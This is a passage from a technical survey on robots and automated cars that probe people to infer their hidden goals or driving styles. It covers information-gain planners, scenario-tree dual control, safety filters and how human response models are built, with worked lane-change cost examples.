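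$$IG(s) - \lambda \sum_g b(g)\,\lVert g - q(s)\rVert,$$

where $q(s)$ is the robot's position and $g$ the position of a target. The second term favours states close to the likely targets. Gopinath and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, so the designer again fixes an exchange rate, this time between information and distance. The response model includes both the user's intended command and the chance of the device registering another, and the researchers fitted it to each participant.

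The robot and the user take turns. On its turn, the robot moves to the highest-scoring state nearby if its belief is too uncertain, and otherwise heads toward the most likely target. During the user's turn, it adds its own movements to the user's, contributing more when it is more confident.

Nine people steered a simulated robot to one of three or four targets, in 432 trials. In half the trials, the robot always used its turn to head for the most likely target. In the other half, it could also seek states that would help it identify the person's target. When it could do this, participants switched modes less often ($p < 0.01$), took fewer turns ($p < 0.001$) and finished sooner ($p < 0.05$). They reached the target in 93% of these trials, compared with 90% of the others. The p-values come from tests for independent groups, but the same nine people took part in both conditions, so the exact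 significance levels are doubtful.

Participants rated the information-seeking robot as quicker to work out their goal, but the other robot as more effective at helping them move toward it. Reported workload did not differ significantly. Javdani and colleagues worried that a probing robot would be unpleasant to use, and this study gives only limited reassurance. It does show that information gain can identify situations where a person's choices reveal their goal, as the disagreement score is meant to do, and that seeking out those situations can save the person effort.

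### When the goal changes

The cooking, hide-and-seek and sip-and-puff experiments assume that the person keeps the same goal. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) consider a cook who switches recipes partway through. The robot has to notice the change and decide which of the cook's earlier actions still matter.

The robot tracks up to three subsets of the cook's past actions, each of which fits at least one recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. If no subset still fits a recipe, the robot concludes that the cook's goal has changed. It then looks for new subsets that fit the latest action, dropping the least general past actions first, since more general ones may still matter after the change. Fetching yogurt, for example, could be part of either a smoothie or a parfait.

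The robot chooses its actions by counting how many plausible recipes each would help and looking for a sequence in which its own actions help as many as possible. Its objective has no term for information gain. Because neither partner can repeat an action, the robot uses up the general steps and leaves the cook with more specific ones. This gives some support to the idea that the generality of the robot's actions also explains much of the 2026 method's effect.

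Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, with three trials of each. Without mistakes, the combined tasks took an average of 28.7 steps. One simulated cook never changed recipes, another changed once, and a third changed once and made mistakes on 10% of moves. The main comparison was a passive method that allows for goal changes in its Bayesian updates but relies on recent actions.

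When the cook kept to one recipe, both methods made their last wrong guess around the middle of the task. When the cook switched recipes, the new method identified the new recipe sooner and needed few extra steps. It also worked well when the cook made mistakes, although a mistake can look like a change of goal and about three-quarters of these runs would contain at least one mistake. The new method has a better memory of past actions and also chooses its own actions more actively, so the comparison doesn't show how much the steering contributed.

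The only physical test was one session with a researcher, who switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method detected the switch quickly, while the passive method took until the last step. The new method needs two to five seconds to choose each action, which may be acceptable in a kitchen but would be far too slow for driving.

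### Probing several people at once

In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a robot estimates the personalities of several people from how they walk around it and each other. Its planner adds up the information gain about everyone the robot can see, along with terms for exploring the space and avoiding collisions, so the robot tends to approach people it has little information about. But with this planner, a robot that only needs to cross a room might spend time learning about someone who isn't in its way.

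The hidden state consists of three personality traits that affect how people navigate. A neural network predicts how someone with a given personality would walk, which lets the robot compare many possible paths quickly. Planning took 0.08 seconds per step with one person and 0.46 seconds with 30. To save time, the planner predicts each person's movements from a single average of the personalities they might have. If someone is equally likely to be aggressive or shy, it predicts how a moderate person would behave, which may not match how an aggressive or a shy person would.

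Ji and colleagues tested this robot with and without the information reward in two simulated spaces, a ring and a square room, with 1 to 100 people in each. On average, the reward reduced the error in the personality estimates by 29.2% and the entropy of the beliefs by 79.9%. In the ring, the effect varied with the number of people.

| People in the ring | Error with reward | Error without | Entropy with reward (nats) | Entropy without (nats) |
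|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.46 | 0.05 | 4.08 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 2.83 | 0.003 | 2.93 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 0.33 | 2.41 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 2.13 | 0.59 | 1.19 |

Probing helped most when there were few people. In a dense crowd, people already had to react to one another, so the passive robot could learn by watching. The table also shows that with five people, the probing robot was almost completely certain about their personalities, but its error was only 23% lower than the passive robot's. Some error is unavoidable because the robot chooses from a fixed list of personalities and the simulated people behave with some randomness. Still, a planner that used these beliefs could be badly overconfident.

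In a study, 20 adults each steered one figure through a simulated crowd that contained the probing robot. The robot's estimates correlated moderately with the results of a personality questionnaire ($r_s = 0.47$). It correctly classified 70% of participants as mainly aggressive or mainly shy, although always guessing "aggressive" would have been right for 55%. Four participants reported unacceptable behaviour by at least one of the other figures. The study had no passive robot for comparison.

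The same adults also watched videos of simulated crowds and judged the personalities of highlighted figures. Their judgments were right 81.5% of the time when the crowd included the probing robot and 63.9% when it included a passive one. The difference was largest in crowds of five figures, where they were right 78.8% of the time with the probing robot and 40.9% with the passive one. It was not significant with ten or 30 figures. So, at least in sparse crowds, the probes prompted behaviour that people could also interpret.

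Ji and colleagues then tried a version of the game with seven autistic and eight neurotypical participants, most of them teenagers. To make the robot less intrusive, they reduced the information weight when the robot had spent time near the participant, then let the weight recover gradually. The robot's estimates were more extreme for the autistic group, and it became more certain about them, which Ji and colleagues link to repetitive patterns of behaviour. But the groups also differed in sex and intelligence test scores. The robot's estimates for the neurotypical participant with the lowest score, 85, were as extreme as those for the autistic group, so the estimates may reflect something other than autism.

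## Planning with branches for each human response

An information reward makes a car test how a person reacts, but the designer has to decide how much weight to give each bit of information. *Implicit dual control* drops this reward and minimises only the task cost. The planner predicts how each possible reaction would change its belief about the person and its own later actions, and it probes only if those changes lower the expected task cost.

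POMDP solvers such as POMCP and DESPOT already work this way, though they come from a different field. Hu and Fisac applied the idea to continuous steering and acceleration in 2022. They describe their planner as the first in human–robot motion planning to actively reduce uncertainty without a separate objective for doing so. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as motion planning, since the table-carrying robot from 2016 also had no reward for gathering information.

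### The tree for a nudge

A *scenario tree* lays out a limited number of possible futures, with a branch for each reaction that the planner considers. For the lane change, the tree looks like this:

```
Belief that the driver yields: 0.60
|
|-- Merge now                            cost 8
|-- Drop behind now                      cost 4
|-- Nudge                                cost 0.4, plus:
      |
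      |-- Driver brakes (58%)            belief 0.93, merge: 1.38
      |-- Driver does not brake (42%)    belief 0.14, drop behind: 4
```

The nudge has the same total cost as before, 2.88, so the car nudges.

If the planner keeps these branches but freezes the belief at 0.60, it becomes a fixed-belief planner. It plans to drop behind however the driver reacts to the nudge, so nudging only adds to the cost, and the car drops behind at once.

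The branches also have to change with the car's action. If the car cuts in hard instead of nudging, the driver brakes with 60% probability, and the two reactions lead to beliefs of 0.99 and 0.01. If the car holds position, both branches leave the belief at 0.60. A planner that fixed the probabilities and beliefs in advance couldn't distinguish between these actions.

### How Hu and Fisac build the tree

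In the overtaking example from Hu and Fisac, a driver's action is a weighted sum of two simpler policies, a focused one that makes room for the car and a distracted one that does not. The weights $\theta$ are a continuous hidden state. The driver's preference for the left or right lane, called the *mode*, is a discrete hidden state.

Each simple policy makes better actions exponentially more likely, which produces probability distributions that are awkward to calculate with. The planner therefore replaces each one with a Gaussian. It centres the Gaussian on the driver's best action, $\mu_i(x,a)$, and sets the covariance $\Sigma_i(x,a)$ according to how sharply the driver's reward falls off around that action. For a given mode, the driver's action $h$ then has the distribution

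$$h \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_i \theta_i\,\mu_i(x,a),\; \sum_i \theta_i^2\,\Sigma_i(x,a)\Big).$$

The covariance depends on the unknown weights, which would make the belief non-Gaussian. To avoid this, Hu and Fisac compute the covariance from an estimate of the weights. The car therefore learns about the weights from a driver's average behavior but not from how erratic that behavior is.

#### Updating the belief inside the plan

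With these approximations, a single formula gives the new uncertainty about the weights. For one weight with variance $P$, it is

$$P' = \left[\frac{1}{P} + \frac{F(x,a)^2}{\sigma^2}\right]^{-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $F(x,a)$ is how much the expected reaction changes when the weight changes by one. The car's action appears in $F$, so the planner can choose actions that make the weight easier to estimate.

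The attentive and distracted drivers from the earlier gradient example can serve as the two policies. For each unit of nudge, the attentive driver slows by 0.8 and the distracted driver by 0.2. If $\theta$ is the weight on the attentive policy and $1-\theta$ the weight on the distracted one, $F$ has a size of $0.6a$. The table uses a starting variance of 0.25 and a noise variance of 0.1.

| Size of nudge | Variance afterwards, standard update | Variance afterwards, as printed in 2022 |
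|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.32 |

The last column uses the misprinted formula mentioned earlier, which adds $\sigma^2/F^2$ to the old variance. Under that formula, a larger nudge is still better than a smaller one, but an uninformative observation erases all the car's earlier information. The extended version of the paper, *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023), gives the standard update. The robot in the 2022 simulations identified people's hidden states quickly, so the code presumably used the standard update too.

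#### Branching, then stopping

The planner draws random numbers $z$ from a standard Gaussian before it starts optimising. At each branching point, it turns them into possible weights,

$$\theta = \mu + \sqrt{P'}\,z,$$

where $\mu$ is the current estimate. Without a nudge, draws of $+1$ and $-1$ would stand for weights 0.5 above and below the estimate. After a nudge of size 2, they would stand for weights only 0.23 above and below it. The sampled drivers therefore move closer together as the optimiser considers more informative actions, and the car can fit its later moves to a narrower range of behaviour. The planner creates branches for every mode and calculates the probability of each by Bayes' rule. The cost of each future counts in proportion to the probability of reaching it.

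Since the number of branches grows exponentially, the tree branches for only a few steps. Hu and Fisac illustrate a tree with two branching steps followed by four without branching. At 0.2 seconds per step, the whole plan covers 1.2 seconds. In the steps without branching, the plan no longer updates the belief with new observations. The algorithm in the 2023 paper instead keeps each future in the mode of its last branch and sets the driver's weights to their current average.

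The result is one large optimisation problem over the car's controls at every node of the tree. A general-purpose solver finds a solution, the car executes the first control, and the planner starts again with an updated belief.

### Does the tree remove the need for a weight?

Hu and Fisac contrast this approach with explicit methods, a group in which they include the planners from Sadigh and colleagues and from Tian and colleagues. Their case for the implicit approach is roughly this:

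1. What matters is the robot's expected task cost, and information is useful only if it lowers that cost.
2. The exact solution of the Bellman equation minimises expected task cost, so it probes exactly as much as is worthwhile.
3. The scenario tree approximates the Bellman equation directly.
4. The planner therefore balances learning against the task automatically, without a weight on information.

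The claim about the Bellman equation is right if the response model is right. The claim about task cost is reasonable, but the planner only counts costs within its horizon. In the earlier car-following experiment, the car took about 50 seconds to estimate how fast the driver behind wanted to go. A 1.2-second plan leaves out the benefit of information that becomes useful that late, unless the designer includes it in the cost at the end of the plan. The designer still has to decide how to weigh collisions against delay. Hu and Fisac tuned this weight, among other settings, for every planner they tested.

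The approximation is the weakest part of the argument. If the lane-change tree branches only once, after the preliminary action, each branch continues with a single type of driver, so the car merges in the branch with the yielding driver and drops behind in the other. The plan's remaining cost is then the same whatever the car did first, so the car holds position, as it does with QMDP. The tree has to branch again at the final decision to include the 7% chance that a driver who has braked still won't yield. The weaker nudge, which was useful only if the driver braked twice, would need three branching steps.

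Coarse sampling can have the opposite effect and make probes look too informative. Suppose the car may make up to two weak nudges at a cost of 0.18 each, and the tree includes only the most typical reaction from each type of driver. The tree gives a 44% chance of seeing the driver brake twice, when the true chance is 30%. The planner predicts a total cost of 3.95 and starts nudging, but the true expected cost is 4.05, slightly worse than dropping behind. However, this kind of tree gives every mode its own branches, so it can't miss an unlikely mode the way a small random sample can.

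The solver may also get stuck at a plan without a nudge, like the gradient search described earlier. Hu and Fisac seem to risk this, because they start their search from the solution of a planner that doesn't anticipate learning. They report that their planner nonetheless behaves very differently from that one, so the solver evidently reaches probing plans at least some of the time.

More computation cannot correct a wrong response model. If non-yielding drivers brake more often than the model predicts, even a perfect tree leads to the same serious mistake as the exact solution. An explicit planner at least has a weight that a designer could turn down if they distrusted the model.

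An implicit planner needs no weight on information, but the designer still chooses the number of branching steps, the samples and the starting point for the search. These choices can determine whether the car probes at all.

### Five planners in simulation

Hu and Fisac compared their planner with four others in simulated driving, using the same inference method for all of them. One added a tuned reward for information gain. Another used a scenario tree but did not anticipate belief updates, and a third was certainty-equivalent. The fourth inferred which equilibrium of a driving game the other driver was following and chose its own strategy to match.

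| Planner | Mean solving time, one person (s) | Mean solving time, three people (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit dual control | 0.478 | 4.03 |
| Explicit, with information reward | 0.481 | 4.17 |
| Tree without anticipated learning | 0.184 | 1.37 |
| Certainty-equivalent | 0.333 | 0.775 |
| Game-based strategy matching | 1.92 | 19.3 |

To compare performance fairly, Hu and Fisac varied each planner's settings, such as its acceleration limits and the penalty for getting too close. They ran 100 trials for each design and plotted the average cost of driving against the collision rate. Both planners that anticipated learning achieved a better trade-off than the others. The explicit planner also kept its collision rate low, but its cost was consistently higher than the implicit planner's.

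One overtaking trial suggests why anticipating learning helped. The implicit planner approached the other car from behind in the middle of the road, which provoked an informative reaction and left room to go either way. When the other driver's lane preference changed at six seconds, the robot car swerved right and avoided a collision. The planners that didn't anticipate learning all crashed. The explicit planner reduced its uncertainty early but missed the more efficient route on the right. In another trial, the game-based planner stayed stuck behind a driver who would have made room.

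#### What the comparison with the explicit planner shows

These results don't clearly count against explicit dual control in general. Hu and Fisac describe the explicit planner as solving the full planning problem with an information reward added to the cost of each step. Its solving time is almost identical to the implicit planner's, which suggests that it also predicted belief updates throughout a tree. If so, it counted the benefit of learning twice, as in the earlier example where an added reward switched the car from a nudge to a hard cut-in. Such a reward can't improve a planner that already minimises the right cost exactly, though it might help one with a short branching horizon.

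The usual reason for an information reward is to avoid this kind of tree. A fairer test of the two approaches would give the explicit planner a cheap one-step reward and let it spend the time it saved on a longer horizon or faster replanning. (The reward in the paper also has the wrong sign for a quantity that the planner minimises, but the explicit planner did reduce its uncertainty, so the code must differ from the printed formula.)

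Hu and Fisac simulated people with the same game-theoretic method they used to build the planner's model of human responses. The results therefore show how well the planner works when that model is close to accurate.

#### Collisions and computing time

In these simulations, the implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15% in every design, including the least cautious. With 100 trials, 15 collisions would be compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 23%. The method does not guarantee safety, because the planner penalizes collisions heavily but can still choose a plan that risks one when no plan avoids it.

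The implicit planner is also too slow for real traffic. The simulation advances in steps of 0.2 seconds, but the planner took more than 0.4 seconds per decision with one person and about 4 seconds with three. Hu and Fisac attribute the increase to the exponential growth in scenarios. In their three-person example, two drivers with two modes each and a pedestrian with four could be in 16 combinations of modes. With one branch for each combination, two branching steps would produce 256 futures, compared with four for a single driver.

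### When a safety filter can take over

The 2023 paper adds a *safety filter*, also known as a shield, that checks each action before the car carries it out. The filter has a set of safe situations and a fallback policy that can keep the car within that set whatever the other driver does. If a possible reaction would take the car out of the set at the next step, the filter replaces the planned action with the fallback. The filter guarantees that the car stays within the set with any planner, but only if disturbances and the other driver's actions stay within the limits the designer assumed.

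Emergency manoeuvres are uncomfortable and slow the car down, and a probe can trigger one, so the filter changes what is worth learning. Suppose the filter replaces the collision penalty of 20 in the lane change with an emergency manoeuvre that has a cost of 6. Merging at once then has an expected cost of 2.4, which is lower than the cost of dropping behind, and perfect information is worth 0.8 instead of 2.4. Nudging first has an expected cost of 2.32, slightly better than merging at once. If there is also a 5% chance that the nudge itself triggers the emergency manoeuvre, the expected cost of nudging rises to 2.62, and the car should merge without probing.

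A planner that didn't account for the filter would still use the penalty of 20 and nudge. *Shielding-aware* planning includes the filter's likely interventions in the plan. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) introduced the idea, and its planner outperformed one that ignored the filter in simulations with recorded human driving. That version assumed the other driver would ignore the car, so it couldn't represent a reaction to a probe.

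Hu and colleagues drop this assumption in the 2023 paper. Their planner takes the tree from the previous time step and simulates each node one step forward to see where the filter would intervene. At those nodes, it adds a simple linear constraint that approximates the fallback policy and depends on how the other driver is likely to respond to the car. Errors in this approximation can't make the car unsafe, because the real filter still checks the chosen action.

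The filter in this design always guards against the worst possible reaction, so it intervenes in the same situations however much the car learns about a driver. Learning helps only by letting the planner avoid those situations more skilfully. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes another line of research, in which the filter becomes less restrictive as the robot's uncertainty about the person changes. With that kind of filter, a probe might also allow the car to do something that the filter would otherwise block.

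#### Overtaking with small cars

Hu and colleagues tested their planner in simulation and on one-tenth-scale cars. Four of the hardware trials started with the cars about the same distance apart. The other car was programmed to make way if the automated car came close enough.

| Planner | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| No safety filter | No guarantee against a collision |
| Aware of the filter, no active learning | Too cautious, failed to overtake |
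| Active learning, unaware of the filter | Overtook aggressively and triggered emergency overrides |
| Active learning and aware of the filter | Balanced safety and efficiency |

These trials illustrate the conflict between probing and safety well, but each row describes a single run. They also favor a planner that probes, because the other car would always make way if the automated car approached. A trial in which the other car did not move over would test whether the planner stops probing in time.

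### Later planners for merging

*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (Knaup, D'sa and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison on real hardware. A small automated car had about 15 metres to merge into a lane with two other cars. One of the two, chosen at random, was friendly, meaning that a person watching the trial increased its following distance only if the automated car tried to merge in front of it. The automated car wasn't told which one was friendly.

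They ran three planners 12 times each. Two used the same basic search, which samples many control sequences and averages the good ones, but only one of these two planners predicted how its belief would change. The third also predicted changes in belief, but its search started from several good plans found at the previous step, added noise to them and refined them repeatedly, so it could keep quite different options open.

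| | No anticipated learning | Anticipated learning | Anticipated learning, better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed merges | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average distance to merge (m) | 10.5 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Average closest distance to another car (m) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Average acceleration (m/s²) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Failed merges count as 15 metres. The difference between 7 and 12 successes would be fairly unlikely by chance ($p \approx 0.04$ by Fisher's exact test). The cars that probed accelerated more but did not, on average, come closer to the others. All three planners ran ten times a second on a small onboard computer, so this kind of planning can be fast enough for real vehicles. The better search also shortened the merge considerably, so finding a good plan mattered as well as counting the benefit of learning.

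The planner from Knaup and colleagues puts no weight on information, but it isn't a scenario tree. It optimises a single sequence of controls, so it can't plan to merge after one reaction and drop behind after another. It predicts one average future belief instead. If the response model is right, that average should equal the present belief, since new evidence can't be expected in advance to shift the belief in a particular direction. But their formula predicts that the nudge in the running example will raise the belief from 0.60 to 0.66. If the two types of driver were equally likely, it would predict no change.

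The formula seems to favour whatever the car already believes, and does so more strongly the more informative an action is. This bias may be why it encourages probing, but the formula doesn't measure the value of information as the Bellman equation does. The experiment is therefore good evidence that probing can help a car find a willing driver, but weaker evidence for the theory behind this planner.

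#### Several lanes and several drivers

Zhu and colleagues extended scenario trees to multi-lane roads in 2026. Their planner chooses the car's motion together with discrete decisions, such as whether to change lanes and whether to pass a vehicle or stay behind it. In one highway simulation, the car moves slightly toward the next lane, and a driver there speeds up to close the gap. The car's estimate of the driver settles on "aggressive", so it stays in its lane until that driver has passed. In a roundabout, it tests whether a driver will let it reach its exit, and goes round again if the driver won't.

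The discrete decisions make the problem much harder to solve. The highway version has 819 integer variables and takes about 0.4 to 3 seconds to solve at each planning step. Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the solver's choices. When the network is at least 95% confident in a prediction, it fixes that decision in advance, and the solver handles the rest. This fixed 76.3% of the discrete decisions. On the test problems, 99.95% of the fixed decisions were optimal, and the planned cost never rose by more than 0.008%. Planning became 2.5 times faster on average, but most planning steps still took 0.3 to 0.65 seconds, longer than the 0.2-second time step.

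The tree is very coarse. It has 31 nodes over eight steps and branches only in the first two, which implies two possible joint reactions at each branching point and four futures in all. Five nearby drivers who may each be cautious or aggressive produce 32 combinations, so a given plan omits most of them.

Two branching steps may also be too few for the car to anticipate learning. In this model, a driver reacts to where the car already is, so the car's first move can influence only the driver's second reaction. The resulting belief could affect the planned cost only by changing the probabilities of a third set of branches, which the formulation as printed does not include. With a third branching step, the car's actions could change beliefs that affect the planned cost.

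The car does make moves that look like probes, so something else in the plan may be producing them. The moves could be meant to influence the driver, since the tree predicts how the driver's reaction depends on the car's position. The planner could also overestimate what it will know later, because each future continues with only one possible reaction at each step. Zhu and colleagues measured their solver's speed and accuracy, but they didn't run a version with a frozen belief, which would show how much of the behaviour comes from anticipated learning.

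## Where the model of human responses comes from

The lane-change example has so far relied on the assumption that 90% of yielding drivers and 10% of non-yielding drivers brake after a nudge. Every method needs numbers like these so that the car can interpret a reaction by Bayes' rule and predict whether a nudge would be informative. The car also needs them for reactions to moves that people rarely encounter. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain plenty of cruising and following, but few half-finished moves toward someone's lane.

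Designers get response models from five main sources.

| Source | What it needs | Reactions to probes that the data lacks | What the person knows about the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | Demonstrations, ideally labelled by hidden state | Extrapolates from the reward | Often the robot's whole plan |
| Traffic equations | A range for each driver parameter | Only those the equations include | Current positions and speeds |
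| Game theory | The objectives of both sides | Calculates them from the objectives | Anything from nothing to the full plan |
| Bank of plans | A list of goals and ways to reach each one | Only those the designer includes | Usually what has happened so far |
| Learned predictor | Many recorded interactions | Unreliable | Whatever the recorded people knew |

### Learning a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from what people do to a reward that would explain it. It usually assumes the *Boltzmann rule*, under which a person picks action $h$ with probability

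$$P(h \mid x,a,\theta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(x,a,h)}}{\sum_{h'} e^{\beta R_\theta(x,a,h')}}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks better actions. When $\beta$ is zero, all actions are equally likely, and at very high values the person nearly always picks the best one. The reward is typically a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable.

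Suppose that after a nudge, braking improves a yielding driver's reward by one unit. If 90 out of 100 such drivers brake, the fitted weight multiplied by $\beta$ is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. If a hard cut-in made braking worth two units, the model would predict that 98.8% of yielding drivers brake, which is close to the 99% in the running example, without using any data on hard cut-ins. This is very useful for a planner that probes, because a learned reward gives a prediction for every manoeuvre. But the prediction is an extrapolation, and a real driver might panic and swerve, which ordinary demonstrations wouldn't show.

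$\beta$ can't be separated from the size of the weights by observing behaviour alone, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction the same. Their product determines how informative a probe looks. If real drivers were half as consistent as the model assumed, 75% of yielding drivers and 25% of non-yielding ones would brake after a nudge. Nudging and then merging if the driver brakes would have an expected cost of 4.2 instead of 2.88, and dropping behind would be better. So a designer who sets $\beta$ by hand partly decides whether the car probes.

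#### The attentive and distracted drivers of 2016

Sadigh and colleagues explain that a good way to get a reward for each hidden state is to collect demonstrations and measure that state directly alongside them. They took a shortcut in their own experiments and created the distracted driver by manually lowering the collision-avoidance weights in a single learned reward.

That reward was learned from demonstrations in which the other cars were automated, followed precomputed routes, and didn't respond to the participants. The demonstrations may have included some close encounters, but no car deliberately probed a participant, so the learned reward had to extrapolate to those cases.

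The model of the distracted driver is a guess, and it may misrepresent distraction. It gives the driver a lower weight on avoiding a crash, which describes someone who sees the danger in time but cares less about it. Someone playing a game on a phone still wants to avoid a crash, but notices the danger late and may then brake harder than an attentive driver would.

A probe also appears more informative the further the designer lowers the weight. In the earlier driver example, the attentive driver had $k=4$ and the distracted one $k=0.25$, so their reactions differed by 0.6 for each unit of nudge. If real distracted drivers had $k=1$, the difference would be 0.3, and the car would have to nudge twice as far to tell the drivers apart as well. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for each hidden state may be hard to acquire and might not be accurate.

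### Traffic equations and games

The traffic models that Sunberg and Kochenderfer use need much less data, only a plausible range for each parameter. The Intelligent Driver Model reproduces some patterns of real traffic flow, but this is weak evidence about how an individual driver reacts to an unusual move.

In this model, the only other car that affects a driver's acceleration is the one ahead. A car edging toward the lane isn't yet the car ahead, so the equation alone predicts no reaction to a nudge. The yielding model from Zhu and colleagues has a separate rule for a car that is close but still outside the lane, and a nudge is informative in that model only because of this rule.

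Crashes can't happen in these simulations because Sunberg and Kochenderfer found no suitable model of how drivers interact just before a crash. When random variation in a driver's acceleration might make a crash unavoidable, the simulator reduces that variation. A model like this can't show how often a reckless probe would end in a collision.

Game-theoretic models predict a person's reaction from what both sides want. They need little behavioural data if the designer already knows the objectives, but they must also specify what each side knows about the other's plans. In a *Stackelberg game*, one side commits to a plan and the other responds to it. The 2016 planner treats the driver as the responder, with full knowledge of the car's next few moves. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues show in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* that a more general model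 reduces to this one when the person's strategy is a correct prediction of the robot's actions.

This assumption can matter a lot for a probe. A driver who knew the car would return to its own lane a second later would have little reason to brake, but a real driver sees only a car drifting over and might brake sharply. The model would then underestimate how much a brief nudge reveals.

Hu and Fisac let the robot be uncertain about what the person expects from it. In their intersection example, the person has one of four modes.

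| Mode | What the person assumes about the robot |
|---|---|
| Nash | It will follow an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing strategy alone |
| Protected | It will do whatever is worst for the person |
| Wishful | It will do whatever is best for the person |
| Oblivious | Nothing, because the person ignores it |

A second hidden quantity describes how far the person also cares about the robot's objective.

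In this example, people respond to the situation and to what they expect the robot to do, not to the action it is taking at that moment, so a probe can work only by changing the situation they face next. None of the modes describes a person who realises the robot is testing them.

### Banks of plans and learned predictors

Ghose and colleagues built their model of a cook by hand. For each recipe, a task structure specifies which steps must happen in order, such as adding strawberries to the blender before turning it on. Other steps, such as fetching the toppings for a stew, can happen in any order. Each valid sequence is one way the cook might behave.

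This approach needs no recordings of people. It also covers situations the robot creates, such as a kitchen where all the shared ingredients are already on the counter, because the structure determines which steps remain. But it leaves out habits. Suppose 80% of pancake cooks fetch the pan first so that it can heat up, while 80% of muffin cooks start with the flour. If the two recipes are equally likely at first, a cook who starts with flour is 80% likely to be making muffins. A robot that considered both orders equally likely for every cook would learn nothing from the cook's first step.

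In the trials with a real robot, the researcher playing the cook described each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognise it by sight. This avoided another source of error, misreading what the person had just done.

For hide-and-seek, Ghose and colleagues wrote a program for each of the hider's strategies, recorded the hider following it from different starting positions, and trained a neural network to imitate it. The predictors are therefore learned from scripted behaviour, including the fixed evasive move that the seeker provokes.

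A predictor trained on recordings of real people doesn't need anyone to specify a reward or list the possible plans. It works best in situations that are common in the recordings, and probes are rare there. Ordinary recordings can also mislead because human drivers choose whom to nudge. Suppose they mostly nudge people who already look willing to make room, so that 90% of the drivers they nudge are yielding drivers. The recordings would show 82% of nudged drivers braking, but if a car nudged everyone, only 58% would brake. More such recordings wouldn't correct the error unless they also captured whatever made those drivers look willing.

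One solution is to record how people react when the robot's car makes the moves. Chen and colleagues collected their 2018 lane-change data in roughly this way, but their participants were playing the role of aggressive or conservative drivers and may have exaggerated.

### When the person acts to teach

In the models so far, people pursue their own goals and the robot learns by interpreting what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person knows. Both benefit if the robot learns it, so the person may do better by acting differently than they would alone.

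A cook who wants muffins might fetch the muffin tin before the flour. The order makes no difference to the muffins, but the robot can tell from the tin which recipe to help with. A cook who was trying to teach would reach for the tin immediately, so the robot would not need to steer the task toward a choice that reveals the recipe.

Drivers don't share a reward in this way, but a willing driver may still brake obviously to signal that the car can move in. Suppose drivers who do this react to a nudge as clearly as they would to a hard cut-in, with braking probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Suppose also that dropping behind lowers the reward by 1, so the ordinary reaction to a nudge is worth nothing.

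| Drivers' actual behaviour | Cost if the car expects clear signals | Cost if the car expects ordinary reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signals | 0.88 | 1 |
| Ordinary reactions | 1.62 | 1 |

A car that correctly expects clear signals saves 0.12 by nudging. If it is wrong, it loses 0.62, because it merges after a driver brakes even though the braking is weaker evidence than the car assumes. Expecting clear signals is worthwhile only if more than about 84% of drivers give them.

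### What a wrong model costs

With the usual cost of 4 for dropping behind, nudging stops being worthwhile once more than about 28% of non-yielding drivers brake, as an earlier example showed. To see what happens on either side of that limit, let $\varepsilon$ be the true proportion, while the car assumes 10%. If the car nudges once, merges when the driver brakes and otherwise drops behind, its expected cost is

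$$0.4 + 20(0.4\varepsilon) + 4(0.46 - 0.4\varepsilon) = 2.24 + 6.4\varepsilon.$$

The last column below gives the lowest cost available to a car that knows $\varepsilon$ and can nudge once at most.

| True value of $\varepsilon$ | Cost the car predicts | True cost of the nudging plan | Lowest cost with a correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 0.2 | 2.88 | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| 0.275 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
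| 0.4 | 2.88 | 4.80 | 4.00 |

Below the limit of 0.275, the error does no harm because nudging is still the right decision. At 0.4, the car merges in front of a non-yielding driver in 16% of encounters, rather than the 4% its model predicts. Under a correct model, the probability that a driver who brakes will yield would be 0.77, which is too low for the car to merge, so the nudge would be worthless.

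Being too cautious, the opposite mistake, loses more on average. A car that assumes 0.4 when the true value is 0.1 drops behind and misses a saving of 1.12, while the overconfident car loses 0.8. But the overcautious car is only slower, while the overconfident one causes four times as many dangerous merges as its model predicts.

Repeated probes can make overconfidence worse. After the driver brakes twice, the car estimates the chance of yielding at over 99%. If $\varepsilon$ is really 0.4, the chance is 88%, and merging has an expected cost of 2.33 instead of 0.16. Even 88% may be too high, because it assumes that the two reactions are independent, and a driver who brakes once out of surprise may well do it again.

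The car can't easily discover its mistake by counting how often drivers brake. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.4, 70% of drivers brake instead of the expected 58%, and the car would need around 70 encounters to be reasonably sure of the difference. Even then, if it assumes its figures for how each kind of driver reacts are correct, it could wrongly conclude that 75% of drivers yield, not 60%, and merge more readily. The outcomes of its merges are more useful evidence, because about 23% of the drivers it merges in front of would turn out to be non-yielding, compared with the expected 7%.

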